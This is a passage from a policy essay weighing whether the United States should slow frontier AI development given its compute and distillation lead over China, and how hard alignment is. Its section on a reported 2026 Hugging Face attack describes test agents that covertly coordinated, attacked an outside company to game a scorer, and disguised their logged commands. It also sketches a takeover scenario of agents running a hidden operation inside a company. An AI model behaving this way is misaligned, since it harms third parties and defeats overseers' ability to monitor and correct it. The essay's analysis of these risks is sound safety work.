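None of the ratios is exact. In the earlier IFP report, Fist and Khan put the advantage at about 10 to 1, attributing the figure to forthcoming work. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, puts the US share of the global total at about 74%. That rules out a ratio much below 3 to 1 but is compatible with any of the higher ones.

The advantage is also smaller between individual companies, presumably because more large companies share the American total. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart.

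### The lead in deployment

The United States is well ahead in revenue and users. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. But Chinese companies give away most of their best models, so people around the world use them without paying.

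According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the United States is ahead in software and AI agents, while China is ahead in physical AI, such as robots. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means staying a year or two behind in models and winning by putting them into factories, drones and robots sooner. If that works, China's economy and military might gain more from slightly worse models than America's do from better ones.

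A shortage of chips makes this strategy harder, because running a model takes chips, not just training it. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot had to acknowledge complaints about Kimi K2's slowness after releasing it in 2025, and that DeepSeek delayed a model to avoid the same problem. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that the low price of DeepSeek's later V4 model means little if the company can't serve many customers.

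Labs could slow frontier research without slowing deployment at all, and Parrack assumes they would keep deploying AI while pacing. A hawk like Feith, who thinks of AI as an industrial revolution, should therefore worry less about pacing than about rules on how businesses use AI. Alexander's example is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which requires yearly assessments from institutions that use AI to make decisions. A large lab can easily afford a compliance department, but a school or a small business may decide not to use AI rather than comply.

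### What the compute lead is worth in months

According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put American models about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. IFP also estimates, partly from DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months by training on the outputs of American models. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to Epoch's estimate of seven.

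Each step up in capability requires several times as much compute as the one before, so the lead in months grows with the number of doublings. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each doubling worth 3.25 months. 80,000 Hours says that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months, so the figures are consistent. The same rate gives these leads for other ratios:

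| American compute relative to Chinese | Lead from compute alone |
| --- | --- |
| 50 to 1 | 18 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| 10 to 1 | 11 months |
| 9 to 1 | 10 months |
| 4 to 1 | 6.5 months |
| 2 to 1 | 3 months |

The choice between 9 and 16 changes the predicted lead by only about three months, but it matters more for estimating the role of distillation. If compute alone would give the US a ten-month lead and the real gap is seven months, Chinese labs have made up only three months by all means combined, including distillation. ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models has a similar effect, since a 13-month advantage and a nine-month gap leave four months to explain.

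Other estimates fall in the same range. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The earlier IFP report cites an American industry estimate of about seven months, but the industry has a reason to guess high because it wants the government's help against distillation. An estimate of three to seven months seems reasonable.

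### How much Chinese labs depend on American models

Distillation is an ordinary technique. CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

Distillation saves Chinese labs a great deal of work. American labs now spend more than half of their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Hindustan Times reports that the share was a twentieth in early 2024. A lab that trains on another model's finished solutions can skip much of the trial and error. In one experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest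 model. Because the examples came from a Chinese model, the result shows how well distillation works but not how much Chinese labs distill American models. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Chinese labs might still manage without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues that Chinese labs do it because it is cheap and convenient. China has plenty of experts who could write training data instead. The paper also argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a good start, and that the big gains come afterwards from the lab's own reinforcement learning. Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs have made genuine innovations. Interconnects' *How much does distillation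 really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that distillation helps most with skills that a lab has not yet built its own training for.

Followers benefit from more than distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where the rider behind meets less wind. Followers know which ideas worked, and they can buy older training data at a fraction of the price. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. American labs can't stop this kind of learning by blocking accounts.

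Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to stop distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and they may cost the company 5 to 7% of its revenue. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from an answer and a short summary. ChinaTalk adds that developers can still see every action a model takes when it is coding, and that coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

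China would have trouble taking the lead even with unlimited distillation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part to avoid trouble with the White House. According to a Chinese news outlet, he also said that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass Claude. If he is right, distillation threatens the American lead less than whatever lets Chinese labs make progress without it.

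### What could end the lead

Theft could end the US lead in model capability fastest, though it would leave the lead in compute intact. A competitor that steals a model's weights gets the whole model, whereas distillation gives it only some of the model's skills. According to both Brundage and the IFP report, AI companies can't yet stop state-backed hackers. The most tempting target would be a model that can automate AI research, because the thief could use it to train successor models.

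IFP recommends that the government build a highly secure data centre for the most sensitive models. It cites RAND's estimate that a small proof of concept would cost $37–50 million, a tiny sum next to what labs spend on training. Parrack argues that pacing would give labs time to improve their security before they have something even more valuable to lose.

The US lead in compute could shrink if China obtains more American chips. According to IFP, the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about ten times as much to use. The gap in usable computing power is smaller because China already obtains American chips in several ways.

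China can buy some chips legally. In January 2026, the United States cleared the H200 sales that Trump had approved in December. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect China's own chip industry, so they instead bought more than a million gaming and design cards that fall just under the American limits. Others smuggle chips, including one network that, according to 80,000 Hours, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million of chips. IFP adds that the US government isn't enforcing rules meant to stop foreign factories from making AI chips for Chinese front companies.

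Renting provides the most computing power. American rules restrict the sale of chips to Chinese companies, but long allowed those companies to use the same chips in data centres abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. Washington has since tightened the rules on renting. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity and that Zhipu has allegedly postponed its releases.

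Chinese chipmaking is the slower threat. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it can't sell them to China. China is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of the AI chips it made in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and Alexander expects catching up to take until sometime in the 2030s. If China did solve its chip problems, electricity would limit it less than it limits the United States, because China already generates more than twice as much.

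### The case for and against chip controls

The best argument for export controls is that they seem to work where governments enforce them. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Controls also limit what China gains from distillation, because a small model can learn less from a large one than a bigger model can. And because chips are scarce, American companies would probably buy most of the ones China doesn't get. Amazon, for example, says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027.

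Chip export policy affects the US lead more than most other policies do. Alexander cites an IFP projection that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling. Under a 2025 proposal to sell China one of Nvidia's best chips, the ratio would have fallen to about two. In the table above, a fall from ten to two shortens the lead by nearly eight months, which is more than the entire US lead in models by Epoch's estimate.

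Critics argue that export controls have failed or will backfire. Bloomberg Intelligence questions whether the controls are useful, given China's gains, and War on the Rocks argues that distillation makes them insufficient. Brookings says they push Chinese policymakers toward a fully self-reliant chip industry and more efficient methods. Others want the US to keep its lead modest so that Beijing doesn't panic and make chips its top priority.

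The evidence for these claims is weaker than the evidence for the effects of enforcement. Chinese labs have come this far largely on American chips, so their success partly reflects leaks in the controls. Chinese researchers lead the world in some methods for making models more efficient, but Alexander argues that Chinese models overall need just as much compute as American ones. When he asks people who think scarcity makes researchers smarter whether the United States should pass much stricter safety rules, which would also leave its labs with fewer chips, they tend to drop the argument.

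When Washington approved sales of the H200 chip to China, Beijing put its own chip industry first. That undermines the argument that selling American chips would make China less eager to build its own. It also means the approval did less damage than its opponents feared.

Chip controls may make diplomacy harder, however. Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it keeps its advantage in compute. But the Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that Beijing is less willing to talk about safety while Washington withholds chips. A safety advocate who mainly wants a treaty has more reason to hesitate over controls than one who wants the United States to slow down by itself.

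### What slowing down would cost

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the useful question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. The answer depends heavily on what slowing down means.

The cheapest proposals are laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require labs to publish safety policies and test for dangerous capabilities. Alexander estimates that such tests would cost a large lab about $25 million, a thousandth or less of the perhaps $25–75 billion needed to train its next major model. People at AI labs told him that delays and added complexity would bring the total closer to 1% of the training cost. He allows another 1% for demands that might follow, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With both costs included, a lab that could have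 trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

At 3.25 months per doubling, this would mean a delay of about three days. Even if Alexander were wrong by a factor of ten and the cost were 20%, the delay would be about a month. He also thinks such rules could help the United States in the race, because some require better security against spies and because location checks would expose smuggling. But his estimate doesn't cover pacing. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next is a much larger demand than a safety report.

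ChinaTalk considers two stronger measures. The first limits what labs can use, for example by capping their research compute or restricting the use of AI to automate research. According to ChinaTalk, this would give up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. The table shows that a cap would shrink the lead from compute by a smaller proportion than it shrinks compute itself. If American labs gave up half their compute, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8 and the lead from compute would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If they gave up three-quarters, that lead would be 6.5 months.

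Distillation could then shrink the remaining lead almost to nothing. But as long as Chinese labs have less compute and depend on American models, they would find it hard to move ahead, because they would have no better models to copy. Their compute disadvantage would shrink as Chinese compute grew, so a fixed American cap would not keep the US ahead forever.

ChinaTalk's second measure is a longer wait before release. Suppose drafting, or learning from released American models, puts Chinese labs six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American labs hold their models back for an extra six months. Chinese labs would lose about six months of learning from new models, so the true gap would stay about the same or even widen. But customers would see American and Chinese models of similar quality, and some might switch to the cheaper Chinese ones. American labs would lose revenue,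 though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to China.

This option protects the lead well but does less for safety. A lab could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the activity that worries Amodei most.

Parrack argues, more ambitiously, that the United States could slow down and still keep up in research. Doubling a lab's compute less than doubles its research speed, because some work can't be done in parallel. He estimates that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. The American lab could therefore match its counterpart's speed with about 29% of its own compute. With 57%, twice its counterpart's compute, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and could use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

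The United States could also run far more AI than China. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. If four American labs each matched it, the United States would have 14 times as much.

Parrack also suggests that pacing might lose no time, because rushing causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release. He may be right, but a steadier pace might not have prevented those setbacks. A company can pace itself and still have accidents, so this argument is weaker than his argument from compute.

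### When pacing could lose the lead

China might pool its compute by merging its labs into a single project. If American law kept US companies apart, Parrack's figure of 3.5 would no longer apply, because it compares one lab with another. But the Chinese project might not be overwhelming. According to Hindustan Times, each of America's tech giants has more advanced chips than all of its Chinese competitors combined. Those giants use many of their chips for other customers, but so do the Chinese companies, and Beijing would have to take computing power away from the factories and services it wants AI to improve. Transformer reported that it has made no concerted move to do so. Pooling would also take time and be hard to hide, so the United States could respond by speeding up or by letting its own labs cooperate.

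If chip controls fail and the United States has only twice as much compute as China, that advantage would give it a lead of only about three months, and China could recover most of that through distillation. A cap that halved American compute would leave the two countries with equal amounts. Someone who wants the United States to slow down alone therefore has a strong reason to support chip controls, and selling advanced chips to China weakens the case for slowing down.

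Chinese labs might also need American models less than the estimates assume. If Zyphra's view is right and they distil mainly to save money, holding back American models would slow them by less than six months. The compute lead would also be less reassuring. On IFP's numbers, distillation explains why a 13-month advantage in compute produces a lead of only about seven months. If distillation explains little of that gap, something else must be making up for China's shortage of chips, perhaps better methods or a weaker link between compute and capability than IFP assumes. American labs couldn't remove either by closing accounts. The recent crackdown on distillation will help test this. If Chinese models keep pace after losing most of their access to American outputs, both reassuring estimates will need to come down.

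Self-improving AI is the most serious difficulty with slowing down. If progress is steady, a three-month delay shortens the US lead by three months. But once AI speeds up its own development, small leads can grow, and China might reach that point while the United States is slowing down.

Compute helps the United States here as well, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers. But Parrack's figure of 1.9 assumes that both labs have equally capable AI and are free to use it. If American rules kept a lab from using AI in its research while AI doubled the speed of its Chinese counterpart, the Chinese lab would be slightly faster despite having less than a third of the compute. Kokotajlo thinks AI already roughly doubles the speed of engineers at the leading companies, so this is a realistic possibility. A limit on compute therefore seems safer for the American lead than a ban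 on automated research, even though automated research is what advocates of pacing most want to slow.

A flexible limit would reduce the danger. Parrack suggests the United States could set its research spending at, say, twice China's, so that American labs could go slowly while Chinese labs did and speed up if they did. But the United States would have to know how much compute Chinese labs were using and what for. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track this the way they track nuclear material, using satellite images, intercepted communications and records of chip sales.

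## How hard alignment is, and whether extra time makes it safer

Safety advocates want to slow down and use some of the American lead to make advanced AI safer. How much safer it would become depends on how likely humans are to lose control of AI and how much each extra month of work would lower that likelihood, two quantities that people often confuse. An operation with a 30% chance of killing the patient isn't worth postponing if it will be just as dangerous next month, but one with a 5% chance might be if a month of treatment would cut the risk to 1%.

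In the same way, believing that AI has a 50% chance of escaping human control is a reason to slow down only if one also believes that slowing down would lower that chance. The size of the risk still matters because it limits how much risk extra time can remove.

### Three cases

The formula for comparing racing with pacing shows how much this matters. Suppose, as before, that the United States has a 90% chance of being first if it races and 70% if it paces, and that *a*, the value of authoritarian dominance, is 0.3. Suppose also that China's AI is as likely to escape control as an American AI built in a race.

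| How hard alignment is | Risk when racing, and for China | Risk when pacing | Value of racing | Value of pacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 2% | 1% | 0.911 | 0.781 |
| Hard, but yields to work | 40% | 20% | 0.558 | 0.614 |
| Nearly hopeless | 95% | 93% | 0.047 | 0.054 |

Pacing halves the risk whether alignment is easy or hard, but that means cutting it from 2% to 1% if alignment is easy and from 40% to 20% if it is hard. Only the larger reduction justifies raising China's chance of being first by 20 percentage points.

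With these numbers, pacing is the better choice if it raises the chance of keeping control of an American AI by more than a fifth. It does so when alignment is hard, because the chance goes from 60% to 80%, a rise of a third. When alignment is easy, the chance is already 98% under racing, so pacing can raise it by only about 2%. Racing is therefore the better choice whenever its risk of losing control is below about 17%, even if pacing would remove that risk entirely.

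That threshold depends heavily on the American lead. If pacing lowered the chance of being first only from 90% to 85%, a rise of about 4% would be enough, and pacing could be the better choice at any racing risk above about 4%.

When alignment is nearly hopeless, both strategies score about 0.05, so the choice between them hardly matters. Stopping alone wouldn't help the United States either, because China would then be first, and that outcome scores only 0.015. Avoiding the likely disaster would require a halt that bound everyone.

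Most people aren't sure how hard alignment is. Under the table's numbers, racing is the better choice for someone torn between "easy" and "hard" unless they think there is at least about a 70% chance that it is hard. If pacing lowered the chance of being first by only five percentage points, a 15% chance that alignment is hard would be enough to favor pacing. Two people with the same doubts about alignment can therefore disagree about pacing because one thinks the American lead is more secure.

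### Who thinks alignment is how hard

Bessent calls the companies' warnings exaggerated and seems to think alignment is easy. Trump seems to think so too, having remarked that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president.

Aschenbrenner doesn't think so, although he wants to race. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) quotes him as calling the control of much smarter AI systems "an unsolved technical problem" and saying that failure could easily be catastrophic. He expects researchers to solve it, partly by using the time that the American lead would give them. He therefore belongs in the middle case, as do many of his opponents.

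Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives numbers that match the middle case. In a comment on *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, he guesses that the risk is around 40% with a token effort and around 20% with a well-run one-year pause. He has "very low confidence" in both figures. Instead of stopping completely, a company could devote half its computing power and researchers to safety for two years, at around the time when AI becomes able to do all of the company's AI research.

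Greenblatt sees only about a 5% chance that alignment would need a pause of 10 to 30 years. But he says even a 50% chance wouldn't really change his strategy, because he would still want to cut the risk from 40% to 20%. Spread evenly over a year, that reduction is about 1.7 percentage points a month. Under the formula, the first month of extra time would be worth taking if it lowered America's chance of being first by less than about three percentage points.

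A larger effort might reduce the risk further. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% after a ten-year slowdown with strong international cooperation, and at 75% if companies make almost no effort to prevent it. The two scenarios also differ in effort and political support, so the gap can't be attributed to time alone.

Kokotajlo also wants about a decade. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with him, describe his team's plan for a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so he calls the race a "suicide race". He would let companies build AI that people can control, and approve AGI only once developers could give numerical safety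 guarantees like those for jet engines. He is willing to wait another couple of decades. A pause of a few months is nearly useless for someone who expects alignment to take that long.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), belong in the last case. They think nobody is close to aligning a superintelligence and that today's methods won't work, though they don't claim alignment is impossible in principle. In their view, a slightly more careful American company would lose control just as a careless one would.

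Amodei's position is less clear. A reader commenting on Tegmark's essay puts Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 5–25%. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's leaders think the risk from misalignment is about a fifth as large as he does, and the risk from totalitarian regimes about twice as large. Both accounts are second-hand, and Amodei has since become more worried. A fifth of Greenblatt's 40% is 8%. At that level, pacing makes sense in the formula only if it uses up little of the American lead.

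All these estimates are personal judgements. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can check how often people lose control of one. But researchers can study how today's systems behave and how well attempts to correct them work.

### What the Hugging Face attack showed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software when some of them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

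METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to make the automated scorer record a success anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never built.

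Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. In about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one command, though only on a small scale.

The inquiry covered only one week of activity, and its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". METR took no payment for the work and stands by its main conclusions.

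Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She imagines agents that keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and bring newer, more capable models into it. As the company hands over more of its work to AI, the agents gradually gain control of the company and the systems it builds. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

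Her estimate depends on how one measures the distance to a takeover. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and nothing in METR's findings shows that they wanted power for its own sake. The attack subsided after many of their runs ended, so it fell well short of a lasting loss of control. One reader suggested that the agents were just trying hard to complete their tasks. Another asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines without an internet connection.

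Better isolation would help, and a hawk could reasonably say that the attack exposed bad security more than a fundamental problem with AI. But an agent that pursues a high score by attacking a company it was never asked to attack is misaligned, whatever its other goals are. A much more capable agent with the same tendency would be harder to isolate. The attack is therefore a good reason to expect more trouble as capabilities grow, although it can't show how a superintelligence would behave.

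It is also weaker evidence for slowing down than it looks. It should raise most people's estimate of how misaligned today's agents are, but it shows little about how much another month of work would reduce that misalignment.

OpenAI's next model had a related problem. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Two months after the attack, OpenAI still hadn't solved the problem, but this time its tests found it before the public had access to the model.

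### Evidence that alignment yields to work

Anthropic has reported better results. It rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, as low. But this is the company's own rating, and its tests have missed serious problems before. When it investigated earlier incidents involving its models, which were similar to OpenAI's but less severe, it found that its pre-release audits had given no sign of misalignment that serious. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution.

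In the same investigation, Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause of the incidents, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models over time. It suspects that changes in training caused the decline, and gives some evidence for this.

Anthropic's August 2026 study *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* tested more directly whether alignment work helps. The company gave Claude ten alignment failures to fix in AI models, including deception. Claude proposed training methods, tested them and tried again. For all ten failures, it found methods that improved the models' scores without making the models less capable.

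On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while methods from human researchers closed 20%. To check that Claude hadn't just learned to pass particular tests, the researchers used tests they had withheld from it and a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The best methods passed these checks and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had practised on.

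These results are impressive, but researchers already knew about all ten failures and could measure them. The Hugging Face attack shows that the worst behaviour may be something nobody was testing for. A superintelligence might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A model 4.7 times larger is presumably still much closer to today's systems than to superintelligence.

A hawk might cite the study as a reason to race, since it suggests that alignment is easier than many people feared, but it could equally be a reason to slow down. Delay gains little if AI can fix misalignment so quickly that companies will always finish in time. But if AI can fix much of it and still needs months to do so, each extra month becomes more valuable. The study shows that work on alignment can be productive, but not how much work will be enough.

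### Does safety research need frontier models?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report one of the best objections from supporters of racing, which is that alignment researchers need stronger models, both to study and to help with the research. If so, slowing AI down would also slow alignment research, and the extra time would do little to reduce the risk.

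Amodei accepts this about the models of 2023 and compares studying alignment in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models can act on their own, deceive people and hack, so he thinks researchers now have plenty to learn from them. The objection is therefore much stronger against slowing down too early than against slowing down at all.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer it with a calculation. If racing makes AI advance twice as fast, companies replace each generation of models in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it in their work. They therefore learn less from each generation before a more dangerous one arrives. This holds even if only the strongest models are useful for safety research, as long as researchers still have something to learn from a model when its successor appears. They probably do, given that METR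 couldn't read all the records of a single week's attack.

Automated research strengthens the argument for extra time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself) expects AI to help greatly with alignment but points out that the amount of time it has will still matter. Suppose AI made safety research fifty times as fast. A one-month delay would then allow about four years' worth of ordinary research, compared with one month's worth in 2023. The most valuable time to slow down would be shortly before AI became too dangerous to use, when it could help the most.

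However, that is also when the help would be hardest to trust. The agents in the Hugging Face attack put enormous effort into looking successful. An automated safety researcher that did the same could produce excellent scores but an unsafe model. Withholding tests, as Anthropic does, is a sensible precaution, but people can only withhold tests they know how to write. Researchers would need to spend some of the extra time checking the AI's work.

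Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that much safety research is useless to a company that can't stop. They use a model of Carlsmith's in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay below the level that developers know how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and tests show how close AI is to it. But if a test shows that the next AI system will be too dangerous, someone has to hold it back. Knowing about the danger does little for a company that feels bound to go ahead because a rival will. Companies therefore need to be able to slow down, whether or not they should do so now.

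### Could the extra time go to waste?

Even a long slowdown might achieve little. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the people behind Kokotajlo's plan, argues that the number of years matters less than what developers do with them. Developers need to get as much safety work as possible out of AI, study the kinds of models that will eventually be dangerous, and be able to use safer methods that are less efficient. For example, today's models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Models that reasoned in a form nobody could read might be more efficient, and companies in a race would be tempted to build them. During an enforced slowdown, companies could agree to ban such models and make up for the lost efficiency with more computing power.

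The author gives these chances of a great future:

| | Chance of a great future |
| --- | --- |
| Ten-year slowdown, well run | 95% |
| Ten-year slowdown, enforced only by strict caps on computing power | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

By these figures, a crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points and running it well adds another 45. The figures are guesses by one person who helped write the plan, and they assume ten years of international cooperation, so they can't show what a delay of one or two years would do. But it seems sensible that running a slowdown well would add more than the slowdown alone, since a company that spent a year's delay improving its products would be hardly any safer.

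The same author warns that an early or badly run slowdown could do harm. It might use up political support and the lead over competitors before AI was advanced enough for the extra time to be useful. Computing power might also build up during the slowdown. If the slowdown then collapsed, companies could use all of it at once, and AI might advance faster than if nobody had slowed down. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that this danger matters more to optimists, because a faster race could hardly make things worse if AI was already 99% likely to cause human extinction, but could make things much worse if the original risk was only 10%. A slowdown of one or two years would presumably let less computing power build up than one of ten years.

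Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company is partly a safeguard against wasting a delay. The evaluators could see whether a company was really using the time for safety research, though they couldn't make that research succeed.

It is less clear where Amodei's year or two would come from. Carlsmith calls using a lead for safety work "burning a lead", and notes that it gives a developer only as much time as the developer is ahead. A year's delay would use up the American lead of seven to nine months, unless Chinese labs also slowed down because they had weaker American models to learn from.

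Individual companies have even less time to spare. Greenblatt expected Anthropic to have little or no lead when it mattered most, and his median guess was that it would be three months behind. Amodei is probably right that a well-used year would make a large difference if alignment is hard but tractable. But the United States might get only some months of that year unless China also slowed down.

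### Would a Chinese developer take less care?

Hawks reply that while a careful developer works on safety, a careless one can catch up. Anthropic made the same point in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up.

Carlsmith gives an example in which AI built by your country has a 50% chance of causing extinction and AI built by a rival has a 60% chance. If the rival is going to rush, you have a good reason to rush too, because your victory would be safer and more welcome. But if the risk were only 10% when neither country rushed, the two could be in a coordination game like RAND's, and you might do better to hold back as long as your rival did.

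A careless China changes the formula's result less than one might expect. In the hard case above, if China's AI had a 60% chance of escaping control instead of 40%, pacing would still score higher than racing, at 0.596 to 0.552. It would score higher even if China's AI were certain to escape, at 0.56 to 0.54. The United States would probably still be first, so halving its own risk would matter more than the greater danger from China.

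The hawks' reply is stronger if pacing achieves less. Suppose pacing lowered the chance of an American AI escaping only from 40% to 30%, and a Chinese AI had an 80% chance of escaping. The overall chance of losing control would then be 45% with pacing and 44% with racing. If the United States slowed down alone, it would make the disaster that safety advocates fear slightly more likely.

The evidence that Chinese labs are less careful is mostly indirect. They tend to release their models sooner than American labs do, and mostly as open weights, so users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Chinese safety rules don't cover models that companies never offer to the public. Chinese labs also have fewer chips, which probably makes it harder for them to set some aside for safety research.

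But releasing a model quickly doesn't necessarily make loss of control more likely. A lab that holds its models back can still use them to build stronger ones. Open-weight models also let outside researchers look for problems the developer missed.

Brakel thought in 2024 that people worried about safety were gaining influence in China. He pointed to a new Chinese AI safety network supported by major universities, and to warnings from Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and a former president of the technology company Baidu. He also named two prominent opponents of restraint, Zhu Songchun and science minister Yin Hejun. Statements by professors and ministers may show where policy is heading, but they are poor evidence of how carefully a Chinese company checks its next model, because these people don't run the labs' tests.

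American practice isn't especially reassuring either, since the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents at Anthropic all involved leading American companies. These incidents don't show that Chinese labs are safer, because American agents are generally more capable and a Chinese company might not invite outsiders to investigate an accident. Still, anyone who thinks an American victory would be safe has to explain how companies that couldn't contain their agents in 2026 could contain much stronger ones.

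American safety work could also make Chinese AI safer, if American labs published what they learned. Carlsmith notes that even a developer that drops out of the race can still provide safety research for everyone. If shared research lowered the Chinese risk to 20% as well in the hard case, the value of pacing would rise from 0.614 to 0.632. Hawks may be reluctant to share such research, because a method that makes AI follow its developers' intentions would also make Chinese AI more useful to the Chinese army.

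## Whether authoritarian dominance or loss of control is worse

Whether American labs should share safety research with Chinese ones depends partly on which would be worse, a Chinese AI that escapes control or one that helps the Communist Party dominate other countries.

Authoritarian dominance means that an authoritarian state controls the most powerful AI and uses it to dominate others. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop their AI systems. In practice, people use both terms for a wide range of outcomes, including some mild ones that don't strictly qualify:

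| | Authoritarian dominance | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | China is richer and more assertive, and its neighbours defer to it | AI agents cause costly accidents before people shut them down |
| Severe | China dictates policy to most other countries for decades | AI systems hold power for good, but people survive |
| Worst | A totalitarian state rules the world permanently | Everyone dies |

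People can reach opposite conclusions about racing by comparing the worst case of one outcome with a mild case of the other. Someone who compares permanent totalitarian rule with the Hugging Face attack will want to race, while someone who compares extinction with a China that bullies its neighbours will want to slow down. A hawk and a safety advocate might agree on how bad all six cases are and still disagree about racing because they expect different cases to happen.

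Losing control might also turn out well. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats control and alignment as separate questions, so one of its four scenarios is an AI that nobody can control but that still improves human welfare. Some philosophers think a superintelligence would discover the right values by itself. Rendall and colleagues reply that it might recognise those values and still not act on them. A good outcome is possible, but it would be reckless to count on it.

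### Why losing control may be worse

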